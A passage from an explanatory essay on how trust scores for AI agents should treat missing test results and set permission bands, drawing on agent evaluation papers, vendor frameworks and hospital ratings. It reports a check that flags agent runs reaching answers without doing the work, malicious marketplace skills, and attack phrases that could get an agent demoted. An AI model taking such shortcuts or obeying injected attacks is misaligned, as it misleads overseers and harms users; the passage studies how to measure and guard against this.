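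The renormalised score does not reflect this. Without the robustness result, it would be 59.45 / 0.65 = 91.5, slightly higher than before, although the shop would know less about the agent. With only the compliance result, it would be 99.

### What each treatment assumes

Renormalising seems to avoid guessing, because nobody has to choose a value for the blank. But it gives the same total as filling in the average of the measured dimensions:

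72.95 + 0.20 × 91.19 = 91.19.

The shop is therefore crediting the agent with resisting about 91 percent of attacks, based on its record with ordinary customers. When the shop did run the test, the agent resisted only 10 percent. Renormalising is defensible when a dimension doesn't apply to the job. It can also be reasonable when a result is missing by accident and the other dimensions are known to predict it well.

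Counting a blank as 0 is a poor estimate of behaviour, since a 0 means the agent obeys every malicious message, and few agents do. It works better for granting permissions because it gives the lowest score the agent could have. An agent that clears a cutoff with a 0 would clear it whatever the test showed. The refund agent, for example, scores 73 with the blank counted as 0, which clears the cutoff of 71. A reader who takes the 73 for a measurement will underrate the agent, so the blank has to be shown next to the score.

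Filling in a missing dimension with a score of 50 is neutral only if 50 is typical. It penalizes an untested refund agent if most refund agents resist 95 percent of attacks, and favors it if most resist only 10 percent. The main exception is percentile scoring, where 50 is the median by definition.

The peer average is the best single guess if the agent resembles its peers and nobody chose which peers to test based on their expected results. It suits decisions about many agents at once, such as estimating how many staff the shop will need for checks next month. It is a much weaker reason to give one agent access to money, because the refund agent would receive 16 points for tests that other agents took.

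Calculating the worst and best cases requires no assumption about the agent and shows what a test could change. To reach 91, the refund agent needs a security score of at least (91 − 72.95) / 0.20 = 90.25. If it resisted 18 of 20 malicious messages in a test, its composite would be 90.95, so it would have to resist at least 19. For a permission that requires only 71, the composite passes even with a security score of 0, so the shop needs the test only if it also requires a minimum security score.

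Withholding the total prevents anyone from misreading it, but the shop then needs a default permission for agents without a total. Without that default, staff will probably average the four dimension scores they can see, which is renormalising with equal weights instead of the original ones.

### When results are missing for a reason

The harm missing data does depends on why it is missing. If a disk failure destroys a random tenth of the refund agent's logs, the remaining logs still give a fair estimate of its success rate. If the logging system loses long conversations more often than short ones, the shop can correct for that by scoring the two kinds separately and combining the scores in their true proportions. The problem is harder when the chance that a result is missing depends on the result itself, as when a developer publishes only good results. The published results alone can't show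 how large the resulting bias is.

Suppose an agent scores 90, 90, 90 and 40 on four equally weighted dimensions, for a composite of 77.5. If the developer leaves out the 40, renormalising the weights over the other three dimensions raises the composite to 90. Filling the gap with a neutral 50 gives 80, and filling it with a peer average of 80 gives 87.5, so the developer still gets a higher score by hiding the result. Of these methods, only counting the missing score as 0 lowers the composite, to 67.5.

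A moderate default doesn't stay accurate. Suppose agents' security scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the shop fills each blank with 50. Developers whose agents score below 50 gain by not publishing their scores, and those agents average 25. If the shop then lowers the default to 25, developers with scores between 25 and 50 publish them, and the agents still without a published score average 12.5. Each time the shop lowers the default to match the average, the average falls again. Some developers will have a reason to hide their scores unless the default is 0.

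That argument assumes that developers already know their scores and that testing is free, but neither is always true. *A Taxonomy and Taxonomy-Guided Benchmark Reduction for Spreadsheet Tasks* (Vasilescu, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports that a full test of Microsoft's Excel Agent, which edits spreadsheets on request, took about four hours and cost roughly $1,000 at retail prices after the team added a new model. A small developer may have a blank because it ran out of money for testing, and a 0 would punish it as if it were hiding a bad result.

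Data can also go missing without anyone hiding a result, as the Excel Agent's logs show. Test runs stopped partway, engineers skipped or repeated tasks, and the storage format changed over time. Vasilescu and colleagues scored each version of the agent on the tasks it had a result for. They point out that a difference between two versions' scores may therefore reflect which tasks ran. The strictest filter they tried required results on only 30 percent of the tasks.

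A worse agent can score higher if more of its recorded requests are easy. Suppose one refund agent completes 95 percent of easy requests and 70 percent of hard ones, and 90 percent of its recorded requests are easy. Its overall success rate is 92.5 percent. A second agent completes 97 percent of easy requests and 75 percent of hard ones, but half of its recorded requests are hard, so its overall rate is 86 percent. The second agent scores 6.5 points lower even though it is better at both kinds of request.

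The remedy is to compare agents on tasks that all of them have attempted. Vasilescu and colleagues used a complete table of 99 runs on 715 tasks to test whether a small set of tasks predicts the full score better when the selection favours variety. Favouring variety beat a matched random choice in all six comparisons on this table. On the larger set of logs, where they filled each blank with the average result for that task, it won five comparisons and narrowly lost one. However, the complete table leaves out some runs and tasks, and the researchers warn that its results may not hold for them.

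### Ranges from two agent tests

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* shows how far missing verdicts can move a result. One of its four checks looks for answers that an agent reached without doing the work. On 97 tasks, the check flagged 25 runs by Gemini 3.6 Flash, cleared 44 and gave no verdict on 28. The flagged share is 25.8 percent if the agent did the work in all 28 and 54.6 percent if it did so in none. Dropping the 28 runs gives 36.2 percent, but the researchers doubt that the verdicts are missing at random.

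| Model | Flagged | No verdict | Flagged share without the blanks | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 | 12 | 11.8 percent | 10.3 to 22.7 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 8 | 15.7 percent | 14.4 to 22.7 percent |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25 | 28 | 36.2 percent | 25.8 to 54.6 percent |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 38 | 7 | 42.2 percent | 39.2 to 46.4 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49 | 3 | 52.1 percent | 50.5 to 53.6 percent |

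On these tasks, the check would have flagged Gemini more often than either Claude model, whatever the 28 blanks would have shown. Gemini's share of flagged runs could be anywhere from third-highest to highest, so its rank against the other two models is uncertain. Ranking the five models by the column without blanks would put Gemini firmly in the middle.

The headline figure for Gemini is 25.8 percent, so a run without a verdict counts in the agent's favour in that figure. When the researchers decide which recorded passes to trust, they count a missing verdict on this check as a failure. Both rules require evidence for the claim being made, whether the claim is that a run cheated or that a pass is sound. Under these rules, a builder can't write "missing = 0" everywhere, because 0 is the best possible result for a measure of bad behaviour.

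The researchers handled another set of missing results differently. They could not rerun the grading program for 11 of the original 108 tasks because of faults in the tasks, so they excluded those 11 for every model. The results cover fewer tasks, but the exclusion does not favour any model.

Gao (2026), in *AgentEval*, gives formulas for reporting such results. With *P* passes, *F* failures and *U* unresolved results, the pass rate lies between

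*P* / (*P* + *F* + *U*) and (*P* + *U*) / (*P* + *F* + *U*),

and the share of results with a verdict is (*P* + *F*) / (*P* + *F* + *U*). Gao ran agents through 32 simulated office tasks, some of which involved refunds. Thirty runs finished, with 23 passes, two failures and five unresolved results. The range is 77 to 93 percent, and 83 percent of the results have a verdict. Leaving out the unresolved results gives a pass rate of 92 percent, near the top of the range.

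All five blanks came from tasks where the agent needed an answer from a trusted person and none was available. Six runs on such tasks did finish, and none passed. The 92 percent therefore mainly describes how the agents behave when somebody answers their questions. Gao adds that the range is not a confidence interval, and that it doesn't bound the true pass rate if the task never defined what a correct result is.

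The other two runs stopped early because an agent reused an identifier for a request with different contents. Gao counts these interrupted runs separately from the unresolved ones. For a permission decision, the shop might count them as failures, because the agent caused the interruption. The pass rate would then start at 23 / 32, or 72 percent.

### One standard, two kinds of blank

HOL's draft standard HCS-25 combines reputation data from up to 17 sources. The score is a weighted average of the sources that contribute. Each source's result is marked ok, missing, timeout, error or stale. Whether a source with no data still counts towards the average depends on its type. Conditional sources, such as a leaderboard rank, count only when they have data. Otherwise, HCS-25 leaves them out and rescales the remaining weights.

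Other sources apply only to a particular group of agents, and the advice for them differs. HOL's *HCS-25 (Appendix): Adapter Catalog (Informative)* covers simple maths and science questions for agents that can chat. A missing answer or a timeout counts as 0, and its weight stays in the denominator. The appendix is only guidance, and implementers may set their own rules.

A third type of source, which includes customer feedback from the Ethos marketplace, is meant to count for every agent. If an agent has no Ethos history, HOL marks the result as missing and computes the score from the remaining sources, which is another example of renormalising.

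HOL's sample record shows how these rules affect a score. The agent scores 99.7 for availability, 73.1 for Ethos feedback, and 92.3 and 85 for two checks of its output, each with a weight of 1, and 86 for maths, with a weight of 0.5. The weighted mean is 393.1 / 4.5 = 87.4, which matches the published total. If the agent had no Ethos history, its total would be four points higher, at 320 / 3.5 = 91.4. If the maths test timed out and the implementer counted it as zero, as the appendix says, the total would be almost ten points lower, at 350.1 / 4.5 = 77.8.

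One reason to treat the two blanks differently is that failing to answer a sum is evidence about an agent that should be able to answer it, whereas a new agent can't help having no customers yet. But the rule for Ethos also rewards an agent with poor feedback for starting again under a new name. HOL says that missing, timeout and error states "never silently pass". The status label keeps the blank visible in the record, but someone who reads only the total would not see it. The standard is still in progress, so the rules may change.

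### Rules that leave gaps lower down

TrustLens' *Trust Score Explained* describes a tool that scores predictive models before release. When a dimension has no data, the tool rescales the remaining weights to total 100 percent. It then subtracts penalties for severe problems and blocks deployment in the worst cases. Like any floor or cap, these safeguards only work on dimensions that have results. If a team never collects data on how its model treats different groups, there is no fairness score to lower the total and no fairness violation to trigger a block. The weight on calibration also rises from 35 to 47 percent when fairness is missing.

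In *Cortex*, Dinu and Zeba (2026) apply a stricter rule to their test framework for coding agents. Their overall index is the plain average of five families of tests, and they publish it only for agents with qualified results in all five. They still report the separate scores and how much of each family the tests covered. This rule prevents the refund agent's problem, but no agent currently has an overall index, because they exclude the security results from their headline figures until the security tests qualify.

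The framework treats missing data more leniently at lower levels. In its bug-fixing tests, part of the score depends on hidden tests that check whether a repair broke anything else. If a task has no such tests, that part gets full marks. In tests that build whole applications, the score for working features leaves out any feature the evaluator couldn't assess. Dinu and Zeba disclose both rules and warn that the strict success rate covers the extra checks only where those tests exist and run. Data can therefore be missing even when all five family scores are present, so a builder has to look for gaps at every level where scores are combined.

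A formula for agent skills goes wrong in a less obvious way. Skills are add-ons by outside developers that give an agent new abilities, and hundreds of malicious ones appeared on one marketplace in early 2026. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, scores each skill from 0 to 1 as

0.3 × provenance + 0.3 × behaviour + 0.2 × community + 0.2 × history.

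Provenance covers who published the skill, and behaviour covers what an automatic scan of its code found. The community score is defined as 0 for a new skill that nobody has used. The history score is 0 for a skill with past security incidents and 1 for a skill with a clean record. The definition doesn't say what a skill with no history should get, but read literally, it gives a new skill 1 because the skill has had no incidents. The lack of a record would then lower the skill's community score and raise its history score.

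The reading matters because the total determines a label. The table shows the result for a new skill that doesn't depend on other skills and whose code scan finds nothing.

| Publisher of the new skill | History counts as 1 | History counts as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous, unsigned | 0.50, "community verified" | 0.30, "signed" |
| Verified organisation, signed | 0.80, "formally verified" | 0.60, "community verified" |

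On the literal reading, the formula would label an anonymous skill "community verified" on its first day, although Bhardwaj describes that level as having usage history and reviews. If history counted as 0, the formula would still label an unsigned skill "signed". Bhardwaj elsewhere calls "unsigned" the default for new anonymous skills, but the formula would not assign that label in either case. Changing the default for history can't fully fix this, because the labels refer to specific facts and a total score can't show which of those facts are true.

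The formula has one advantage over renormalising. Bhardwaj proves that raising any of the four signals never lowers the total, which holds because every signal always has a value. Under renormalising, a new result lowers the total whenever it is below the current average. If the refund agent took the security test and scored 80, its composite would fall from 91.2 to 89.0 and it would lose the Autonomous band, so its developer would do better to skip the test.

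### AgentRisk's 974,000 agents

*We Recalculated 974K Agents*, by the developers of AgentRisk, a public site that rates agents, describes how the site changed its treatment of missing data. In the old system, a dimension with no data received a 2.5. The developers report that 98 percent of dimension scores were defaults, mostly because the site had no data, and that 84.6 percent of agents had totals between 2.0 and 2.9. This is the only account here of a large scheme making such a change, and nobody outside AgentRisk appears to have checked it.

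Filling in missing dimensions with a default value pushes total scores closer together. If four of five equally weighted dimensions default to 2.5, a very bad score of 0 on the fifth gives a total of 2.0, and a very good score of 4.5 gives only 2.9.

The new system instead leaves out dimensions that have no data and rescales the weights of the rest. Consistency is still blank for nearly every agent, because almost all the records were added to the database in one batch and have no history of changes. AgentRisk now excludes it from the total, which is more honest than inventing a value. The share of agents scoring between 2.0 and 2.9 fell to 65.6 percent, just above the target of 55 to 65 percent.

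The new scores are more spread out, but that doesn't show that higher-scoring agents behave better. The developers kept three signals that separate the agents in their data: the length of an agent's description, the sites that list it and the platform it comes from. None of these records what an agent does. When behavioural dimensions are blank, renormalising moves their weight onto signals like these, so a long description can count for more when nobody has tested the agent. The system also stretches differences between agents on the same platform by converting scores to percentiles, which can widen the spread without any new evidence.

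The developers added a label for how much real data is behind each score, but admit it doesn't work yet. An agent is "verified" if five of its dimensions have real data, but so little counts as real data that almost any agent with a description and a source link qualifies. A coverage rule needs to require a minimum amount of relevant evidence for each dimension, not just count filled fields.

### Minimum measures for hospital stars

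American hospital ratings have had to handle missing data for years, and their rules are stricter than those of most agent scores. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs public health insurance for older people, gives hospitals one to five stars. Under the method it adopted in 2021, mortality, safety of care, readmissions and patient experience each have a weight of 22 percent, and timely and effective care has 12 percent. If a hospital has no results in one of these groups, the agency spreads that group's weight over the others in proportion to their weights. Without safety results, for example, mortality would count for 28 percent.

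The agency allows this only if a hospital has at least three measures in each of at least three groups, one of which must be mortality or safety. Hospitals below that minimum get no stars. The agency also sorts hospitals by whether they have at least three measures in three, four or five groups and assigns stars within each set, so that a hospital with many missing measures isn't compared directly with one that has none missing.

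Renormalising is easier to defend for hospitals than for agents. Many hospital figures are missing because a small hospital treats too few patients of one kind to give a reliable figure, whereas an agent's developer can often decide whether a test happens. The refund agent would also pass if the shop copied the hospital rule. The agent has results on four of five dimensions, and its compliance result alone would be enough if the shop required "compliance or security".

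### A procedure for the shop

The shop should record why each blank exists before it calculates anything, because the four common reasons call for different treatment.

| Reason for the blank | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Not applicable | Tool-failure tests for an agent without tools | Drop the dimension and renormalise for every agent in that job |
| Not tested | Nobody has sent the agent malicious messages | Keep the weight and report the range |
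| Test failed to run | The test database never started | Run it again and publish the number of lost runs |
| Withheld | The developer has a result but won't share it | Count it as the worst possible score |

"Not applicable" needs the tightest control because it is the only reason for missing data that removes a dimension from the total score. The shop should use the job description to decide which dimensions don't apply, before anyone sees results, and make the same exclusions for every agent that does the job. If an agent often crashes the test, or more than a few percent of runs are lost, the shop should investigate the cause before dropping any failed runs. An outsider usually can't tell a withheld result from a test that never happened, so when developers do their own testing, it is safest to give both the same score, at the lower end of the range.

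Each dimension then needs a minimum evidence count. If the shop requires 30 independent observations, robustness falls short with its ten trials, and coverage drops from 0.80 to 0.65. The ten trials are still worth something, so the shop can use their Wilson interval of 60 to 98 instead of the full range from 0 to 100. With security blank, the composite then runs from

59.45 + 0.15 × 59.6 + 0 = 68.4

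to

59.45 + 0.15 × 98.2 + 20 = 94.2.

The lower end is now in the Supervised band. It combines two kinds of uncertainty, because the robustness interval covers variation that chance could plausibly produce, while the security range covers every possible result. The lower end is therefore a cautious figure for granting permissions rather than a forecast of the agent's score.

Setting a minimum coverage limits the score range that missing weight can produce. With a minimum of 0.80, the range can't exceed 20 points, so in the shop's scheme it touches at most two neighbouring bands. But coverage counts all weight equally, and the refund agent reached exactly 0.80 with no security test. The shop therefore also needs a list of mandatory dimensions. For an agent that can send money to strangers, the list should include security and compliance. If either result is missing, the agent shouldn't pay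 refunds unchecked, whatever its total score. Consistency can stay off the list, since a floor for it was also hard to justify.

Any score that falls short of a minimum is provisional. The shop would publish the refund agent's score as "68 to 94, provisional, coverage 0.65, security not tested". If the payment system accepts only one number, the shop should send 68, because a label in a separate field is easy to lose. The shop's trust bands determine what an agent may do while its score is provisional. The label should also have an expiry date, or an agent could remain provisional for years while people get used to its score.

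For the refund agent, the cheapest way to deal with the missing security score is to measure it. The $2,400 that the shop wastes on every 1,000 unnecessary checks would pay for many malicious test messages. Twenty messages would be too few, because the minimum is 30. Even if the agent resisted 19 of the 20, the 95 percent interval for its security score would run from 76 to 99, and the agent needs a security score of at least 90.25 to reach the Autonomous band.

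## Dividing the score into trust bands

A trust band is a range of scores that determines what an agent may do. A payment system can't use a score of 74.95 until someone has decided what an agent with that score may do. Bands also discard information. In the shop's scheme, agents with scores of 71 and 90 get the same permissions, while agents with 90.9 and 91.1 get different ones, although the shop's tests are far too coarse to distinguish those last two scores.

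Bands listed in whole numbers need a rule for scores that fall between them. The shop copied its four bands from AWS, which lists ranges such as 41 to 70 and 71 to 90. With anchored compliance, the refund agent scored 70.7, between those two ranges. The shop doesn't round scores, so the agent was Supervised, but rounding would have made it Trusted.

### A cut from two prices

Suppose a check costs $2 and catches every error, and a wrong refund costs $100. Paying refunds without a check is then cheaper if fewer than 2 percent of them are wrong ($2 / $100). The shop needs 149 correct refunds in a row to support an error rate below 2 percent at 95 percent confidence, by the clean-record formula, and checking them costs $298.

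| Action | Cost of an error | Break-even error rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small refund | $10 | 20 percent | 14 |
| Ordinary refund | $100 | 2 percent | 149 |
| Large refund | $500 | 0.4 percent | 748 |
| Deleting a customer database | $50,000 | 0.004 percent | about 75,000 |

The agent can't realistically build a long enough record to be given permission for the deletion. At ten deletions a day, that would take 20 years, and the count would restart whenever someone changed the agent's model. The shop can keep a person in charge of deletions or reduce the loss from a mistaken one. AWS's design records the state of the system before each action so that operators can undo it. If a backup cuts the loss from $50,000 to $100, the agent needs the same record for a deletion as for an ordinary refund.

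In practice, the person will miss some wrong refunds. If they catch 80 percent, the break-even rate rises to 2 / (0.8 × 100), or 2.5 percent, because each $2 check prevents less loss on average. But they also decide which refunds are recorded as correct, so the errors they miss make the agent's record look better than it should.

Asking for 95 percent confidence is stricter than the prices alone require. The refund agent broke a rule in 5 of 500 tasks. If each violation is a wrong refund, the expected loss is about $1 per refund, while a check costs $2. But an agent with a true error rate of 2 percent would break a rule in 5 or fewer of 500 tasks about 6.5 percent of the time, so the record narrowly misses the standard. A shop that insists on the standard therefore pays $2 per refund to avoid an expected loss of about $1. That seems reasonable for a few weeks with a new agent, since customers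 may learn to exploit it once the checks stop, but it is hard to defend permanently.

These prices set a limit on wrong refunds, but a cutoff on the composite score doesn't enforce it. An agent that scores 100 on the other four dimensions reaches 91 with a compliance score of 64, which means it breaks a rule in 36 percent of its tasks. The 2 percent limit therefore has to be applied separately from the composite, as a floor is, and the cutoff of 91 needs some other justification.

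### Cuts set by judges

Schools and licensing bodies have long had to set cut scores. Zieky and Perie argue in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement* that all cut scores rest on judgement, and that there is no "true" cut score that even a perfect panel could find. Several of the methods they describe ask judges to imagine a borderline candidate, the weakest one who still deserves to pass, and estimate how that person would do on each question.

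The shop could do the same by asking its fraud analysts and support staff to imagine the weakest agent they would allow to pay refunds unchecked, and to estimate the chance that this agent completes each of the 500 test tasks. If the estimates add up to 470, the cut for task success is 94. Zieky and Perie cite research in favour of 10 to 15 judges, more people than many shops employ. They also want judges to see how real candidates perform, so that the judges don't set an impossible standard, such as requiring students to run a mile in three minutes. For a new kind of agent, there may be little performance data to show them.

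Raising a cut keeps out more bad agents but also more good ones, and lowering it lets in more of both. Zieky and Perie regard the balance between these errors in schools as a question of values, but they find it easy to decide for airline pilots, where passing someone who deserves to fail is clearly worse. The shop is closer to the pilots' case because it can estimate, at least roughly, what each error would cost.

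### The rules of AWS and Microsoft

AWS and Microsoft disagree about how much trust a new agent should start with.

| | AWS | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers | Four, from 0 to 100 | Five, from 0 to 1,000 |
| New agent | Lowest tier, whatever its test results | 200 to 600, depending on its origin, or 70 percent of its parent's score if another agent created it |
| Promotion | Score 5 points above the tier's lower limit for a whole 50-action window | At least 7 days of observation, and a gain of at most 50 points a day |
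| Demotion | Immediate | Immediate drop in score after a violation |
| Idle agent | No decay described | Loses 2 points a day after the first week |
| Permissions | Set by tier | Set by action, with a minimum score for each |

In Microsoft's calibration guide, an agent with a registered identifier and a verified sponsor starts at 600. The strictest of the guide's three sets of minimum scores, for regulated industries, requires 600 to write data. A Microsoft code example accepts scores equal to the minimum, so the new agent can write data before anyone has observed its behavior. The most permissive set, for internal tools and experiments, requires 500 to deploy software, so the new agent can do that too.

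When one agent creates another, the new agent starts with 70 percent of its parent's score. A parent with the maximum score of 1,000 therefore produces a child with 700, which is in the tier Microsoft describes as established and free of recent violations. AWS is more careful with delegation and gives the delegated action the lowest tier of any agent in the chain.

The practical argument for Microsoft's approach is that a company that has registered an agent and named a person responsible for it already knows something about it, and that an agent that can't write anything can't do much work. But the starting score puts this knowledge on the same scale as behaviour, so a score of 600 could belong to an agent that has worked well for a month or to one that has just been added.

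The cutoffs also differ within Microsoft's toolkit. The Standard tier starts at 500 in the guide but at 400 in Microsoft's *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring*, so an agent with 450 points is Probationary in the first and Standard in the second. That tutorial puts scores from 200 to 399 "under observation", yet by default the software revokes any agent that drops below 300. The guide's rule for decay also conflicts with its example. Under the rule, decay stops at the lower limit of the agent's current tier, but in the example a Verified Partner, whose tier starts at 900, can decay to 700.

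Microsoft's TypeScript package, for programs that run on Node.js, uses a third scheme, with four tiers between 0 and 1. A new agent starts at 0.5. By default, each success adds 0.05 and each failure subtracts 0.10. The Trusted tier begins at 0.60, so two successes are enough, and seven lead to the Verified tier, which typically carries full access. After seven clean trials, a failure rate of 35 percent is still plausible. Worse, the average change per action is

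0.05 × *p* − 0.10 × (1 − *p*) = 0.15*p* − 0.10,

where *p* is the agent's success rate. This is positive whenever *p* is above two thirds, so a busy agent that fails one task in four will drift towards the top tier. Idle agents lose 5 percent of their score every hour. An agent that ends the working day with a perfect 1.0 would be down to 0.599 ten hours later, just below Trusted, although nothing about it has changed.

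Neither AWS's post nor Microsoft's guide reports calibrating its tier boundaries against data, such as how often agents in each tier went on to make errors. AWS offers its boundaries as a "starting template", and Microsoft tells customers to choose minimum scores according to their tolerance for risk. Both are reasonable advice, but customers would need to collect their own evidence to support specific cutoffs such as 91 or 700.

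### Falling out of a band by chance

Suppose that the score is simply the share of successful actions in the last 50. To reach 91, an agent needs 46 successes, since 45 is only 90 percent. If the agent's true success rate is 92 percent and its actions are independent, the chance of 45 or fewer successes is

sum over *k* from 0 to 45 of C(50, *k*) × 0.92^*k* × 0.08^(50 − *k*) = 0.37,

where C(50, *k*) is the number of ways to arrange *k* successes among 50 actions. The agent deserves the top band and misses it in 37 percent of windows. An agent with a true rate of 88 percent, which doesn't deserve it, gets in 27 percent of the time.

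Educational testing has two measures for this. Classification accuracy is the share of candidates who land in the category that their true ability merits. Classification consistency, as Lee (2005) defines it, is the level of agreement between the categories from two equivalent versions of a test. For the agent with a 92 percent success rate, two separate windows agree with probability

0.63² + 0.37² = 0.53.

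Zieky and Perie note that with a consistency of 50 percent, a test is no better than flipping a coin.

The problem mostly affects agents near a cut. An agent with a true success rate of 98 percent drops below 91 in only 0.3 percent of windows. Puhan, a researcher at the Educational Testing Service, found the same pattern in 29 certification tests for teachers. Consistency ranged from 0.760 to 0.999 and was higher when the average score was further from the cut. Builders can look at where their agents' scores cluster and avoid putting a cut there if the consequences of placing it elsewhere are acceptable.

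Test makers usually can't make people sit an exam twice, so they use a statistical model to estimate consistency from a single sitting. *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Composite Scores* (Livingston and Lewis, 1993) presents a method that also works for weighted composites. It is easier for the shop to give the agent a second set of tasks and see whether the band changes. The shop should do this before relying on the 37 percent, because AWS's actual score averages five dimensions and may fluctuate more or less than a simple success rate.

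### What the remedies cost

AWS uses separate cuts for promotion and demotion. An agent needs a score of 96 to enter the top tier and 91 to stay in it. The higher cut usually keeps weak agents out, since an agent with a true success rate of 88 percent reaches 96 in only 5 percent of windows. But an agent with a true rate of 95 percent, well above the 91 needed to stay, reaches 96 in only 54 percent of windows, and AWS requires the score to stay at 96 or above for a whole window.

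The gap also makes an agent's band depend on its previous band. With a security score of 10, the refund agent has a composite of 74.95. It stays Trusted if it was already in that band, but moving up from Supervised requires 76. Even a perfect security score would raise its composite only to 92.95, which is too low to enter the Autonomous band.

A 5-point gap between the promotion and demotion thresholds makes tier changes less frequent but does not prevent them, so AWS's claim that an agent at a boundary "cannot flap between tiers" is too strong. With a true success rate of 94 percent and windows of 50 actions, an agent scores 96 or more in 42 percent of windows and less than 91 in 18 percent. The standard deviation of its score is over 3 points, so the gap covers only about one and a half standard deviations.

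Longer windows reduce the chance fluctuations themselves.

| Actions in the window | Agent with a 92 percent success rate scores below 91 | Agent with an 88 percent success rate scores 91 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37 percent | 27 percent |
| 200 | 25 percent | 11 percent |
| 500 | 18 percent | 2 percent |
| 2,000 | 5 percent | under 0.1 percent |

As with the forgetting factor, a longer window makes the score react more slowly. Suppose a careless change to the instructions cuts an agent's success rate from 98 to 70 percent. On average, a score based on the last 50 actions drops below 91 after about 13 actions, four of them failures. With a 2,000-action window, the same drop takes about 500 actions, 150 of them failures. A long window is therefore better suited to deciding promotions and a short one to deciding demotions.

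The shop could also promote an agent only when the lower end of its confidence interval is above the cut. With a cut of 91 and a 50-action window, only agents with a perfect record would pass, and an agent with a true success rate of 98 percent would have a perfect record only 36 percent of the time. Over a longer window, an agent with an observed rate of 96 percent would pass after about 126 actions, while one at 92 percent would need over 3,100. The rule is slow only for agents close to the cut, where a mistake does the least harm. That makes it better than a fixed gap of 5 points, which stays the same however many actions the agent has taken.

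A minimum evidence count is cruder and easier to explain. Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, proposes one for agents that jointly maintain a knowledge base. A newcomer stays in Tier 0 until it has completed a minimum number of interactions, however high its reputation score. Its votes carry the minimum weight, it can't review other agents' work, and its contributions get extra scrutiny. Tier 1 requires both the minimum count and a minimum reputation, and Tier 2 requires a higher reputation. Johnson lets the operator set the minimum count.

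Johnson also handles idle agents more sensibly than Microsoft does. The reputation score is the mean of a Beta distribution, and decay shrinks the positive and negative evidence by the same proportion, so an idle agent's score stays the same while the evidence behind it shrinks. At the decay rate in Johnson's simulation, the evidence halves in about 69 rounds. However, the tiers as written depend on the undecayed interaction count, so an idle agent keeps its tier unless the operator also applies the decay to that count.

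The evidence for the scheme comes from simulated agents. With moderate numbers of bad actors, the share of accepted entries that were good fell from 82.6 to 79.4 percent when reputation weighting was turned off. Johnson switched off several mechanisms one at a time, but not the tier rules, so the result supports weighting votes by reputation more than it supports the minimum count.

Other schemes set a minimum time instead. Microsoft requires seven days before a promotion. *The Agentic Trust Framework* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) has four levels, from Intern to Principal, and requires at least two, four and eight weeks before the successive promotions. An agent also needs an accuracy above 95 percent to become a Senior and above 99 percent to become a Principal. Both promotions require no critical incidents and approval from named people. The framework sets no minimum number of actions.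 To show an error rate below 1 percent, an agent needs 299 actions without an error, or 38 a week for eight weeks. An agent that handles ten refunds a week would have only 80 actions after eight weeks.

The framework lists automated refunds, within limits, as a job for a Senior agent, and an error rate just under 5 percent would be low enough for promotion to that level. If checking a refund costs $2, leaving refunds unchecked at that error rate makes sense only if a wrong refund costs less than about $40. The approvers could catch a case where wrong refunds cost more, provided that one of them knows both costs.

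### Why demotion can be quick

Fast demotion and slow promotion make financial sense for the shop, even though they look unfair to the agent's developer. Suppose an agent with a 1 percent error rate loses its permission by bad luck and has to complete 149 checked refunds to get it back. Each check costs the shop $2 and avoids an expected loss of $1, so the wrongful demotion costs it $149. If another agent starts getting 30 percent of its refunds wrong, each unchecked refund costs the shop an average of $28 more than a checked one, so six unchecked refunds cost it more than the wrongful demotion did.

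This holds only when demotions are fairly rare. If the score covers the last 50 actions, an agent with a true success rate of 92 percent has at most a 10 percent chance of staying above 91 at every check through 250 actions. The shop would end up checking nearly all of its refunds, and it might as well have set a higher cut from the start.

A trigger for immediate demotion can also let outsiders harm the agent. AWS compares every tool call with a list of known attack phrases. A match blocks the call and lowers the agent's trust score, and AWS also demotes an agent when it detects such an attack. If the refund agent copies complaints word for word into a ticket, a malicious customer could get it demoted by including one of the phrases. The shop should demote an agent for obeying an attack but investigate if it only received one.

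Demotion depends on somebody noticing the failures, which gets harder as the agent gains autonomy. People see everything an agent does in the Probation band, but only the actions they audit in the Autonomous band. If they audit one refund in ten, it takes 500 refunds to build a record of 50 checked actions. AWS adds test cases with known correct behaviour to live traffic, which continues to provide some evidence without anyone reading real cases.

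### Where a new agent starts

AWS puts every new agent on Probation regardless of its test results. For the refund agent, the shop would disregard 500 test tasks and judge it on a window of 50 live actions. The argument for this rule is that tests may not resemble the job and developers can tune an agent to pass them. However, an agent on Probation can only read and list records, so the shop would promote it on the basis of 50 successful lookups, which are weak evidence that it will pay the right refunds.

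A better first band lets the agent make real decisions without carrying them out. The Cloud Security Alliance's Junior agents prepare transactions and wait for a person to approve each one. Microsoft's toolkit has a "shadow mode", which intercepts an agent's requests, records them and returns simulated results. With either method, the shop can collect its 149 refund decisions before the agent issues any refunds unchecked. Approval on live cases gives better evidence, because shadow mode needs someone to judge the decisions afterwards and simulated payments never lead to customer complaints.

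Test results can still affect which band an agent starts in. An agent with a strong record on realistic tests could start in the Supervised band, where a person approves each refund before it goes out, while one without such a record would start with read-only access. This is nearly as safe as AWS's rule, because neither agent could initially pay a refund on its own.

### How many bands the data can support

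Each cut adds a border that agents can cross by chance. An agent with a true success rate of 81 percent is in the middle of the shop's Trusted band, and it lands in that band in 93 percent of 50-action windows. If the shop split the band at 81, the agent would land in the upper part in 49 percent of windows and in the lower part in 44 percent.

When an agent succeeds in about 80 percent of 50 actions, the 95 percent interval for its success rate is about 22 points wide, slightly wider than the whole Trusted band. A builder who wants twice as many bands at the same reliability needs four times as many actions, because the interval has to be half as wide.

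Educational tests use few categories, even though they have far more candidates and decades of practice. According to Hambleton (1999), American state assessments commonly have three to five, and the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the main national survey of pupils, has four. Zieky and Perie recommend no more than three or four because additional categories are hard to tell apart. AWS's four tiers meet that limit and Microsoft's five exceed it by one, but a 50-action window probably provides too little data for even four.

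The number of different permissions also limits the number of useful bands, since two bands with the same permissions have the same effect. For refunds, the shop only has to decide whether a person checks the payment first, which takes one cutoff. It could add a second cutoff by treating small and large refunds differently, so that the agent pays $10 refunds without a check after 14 clean trials and $100 refunds after 149.

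## Testing whether the score predicts anything

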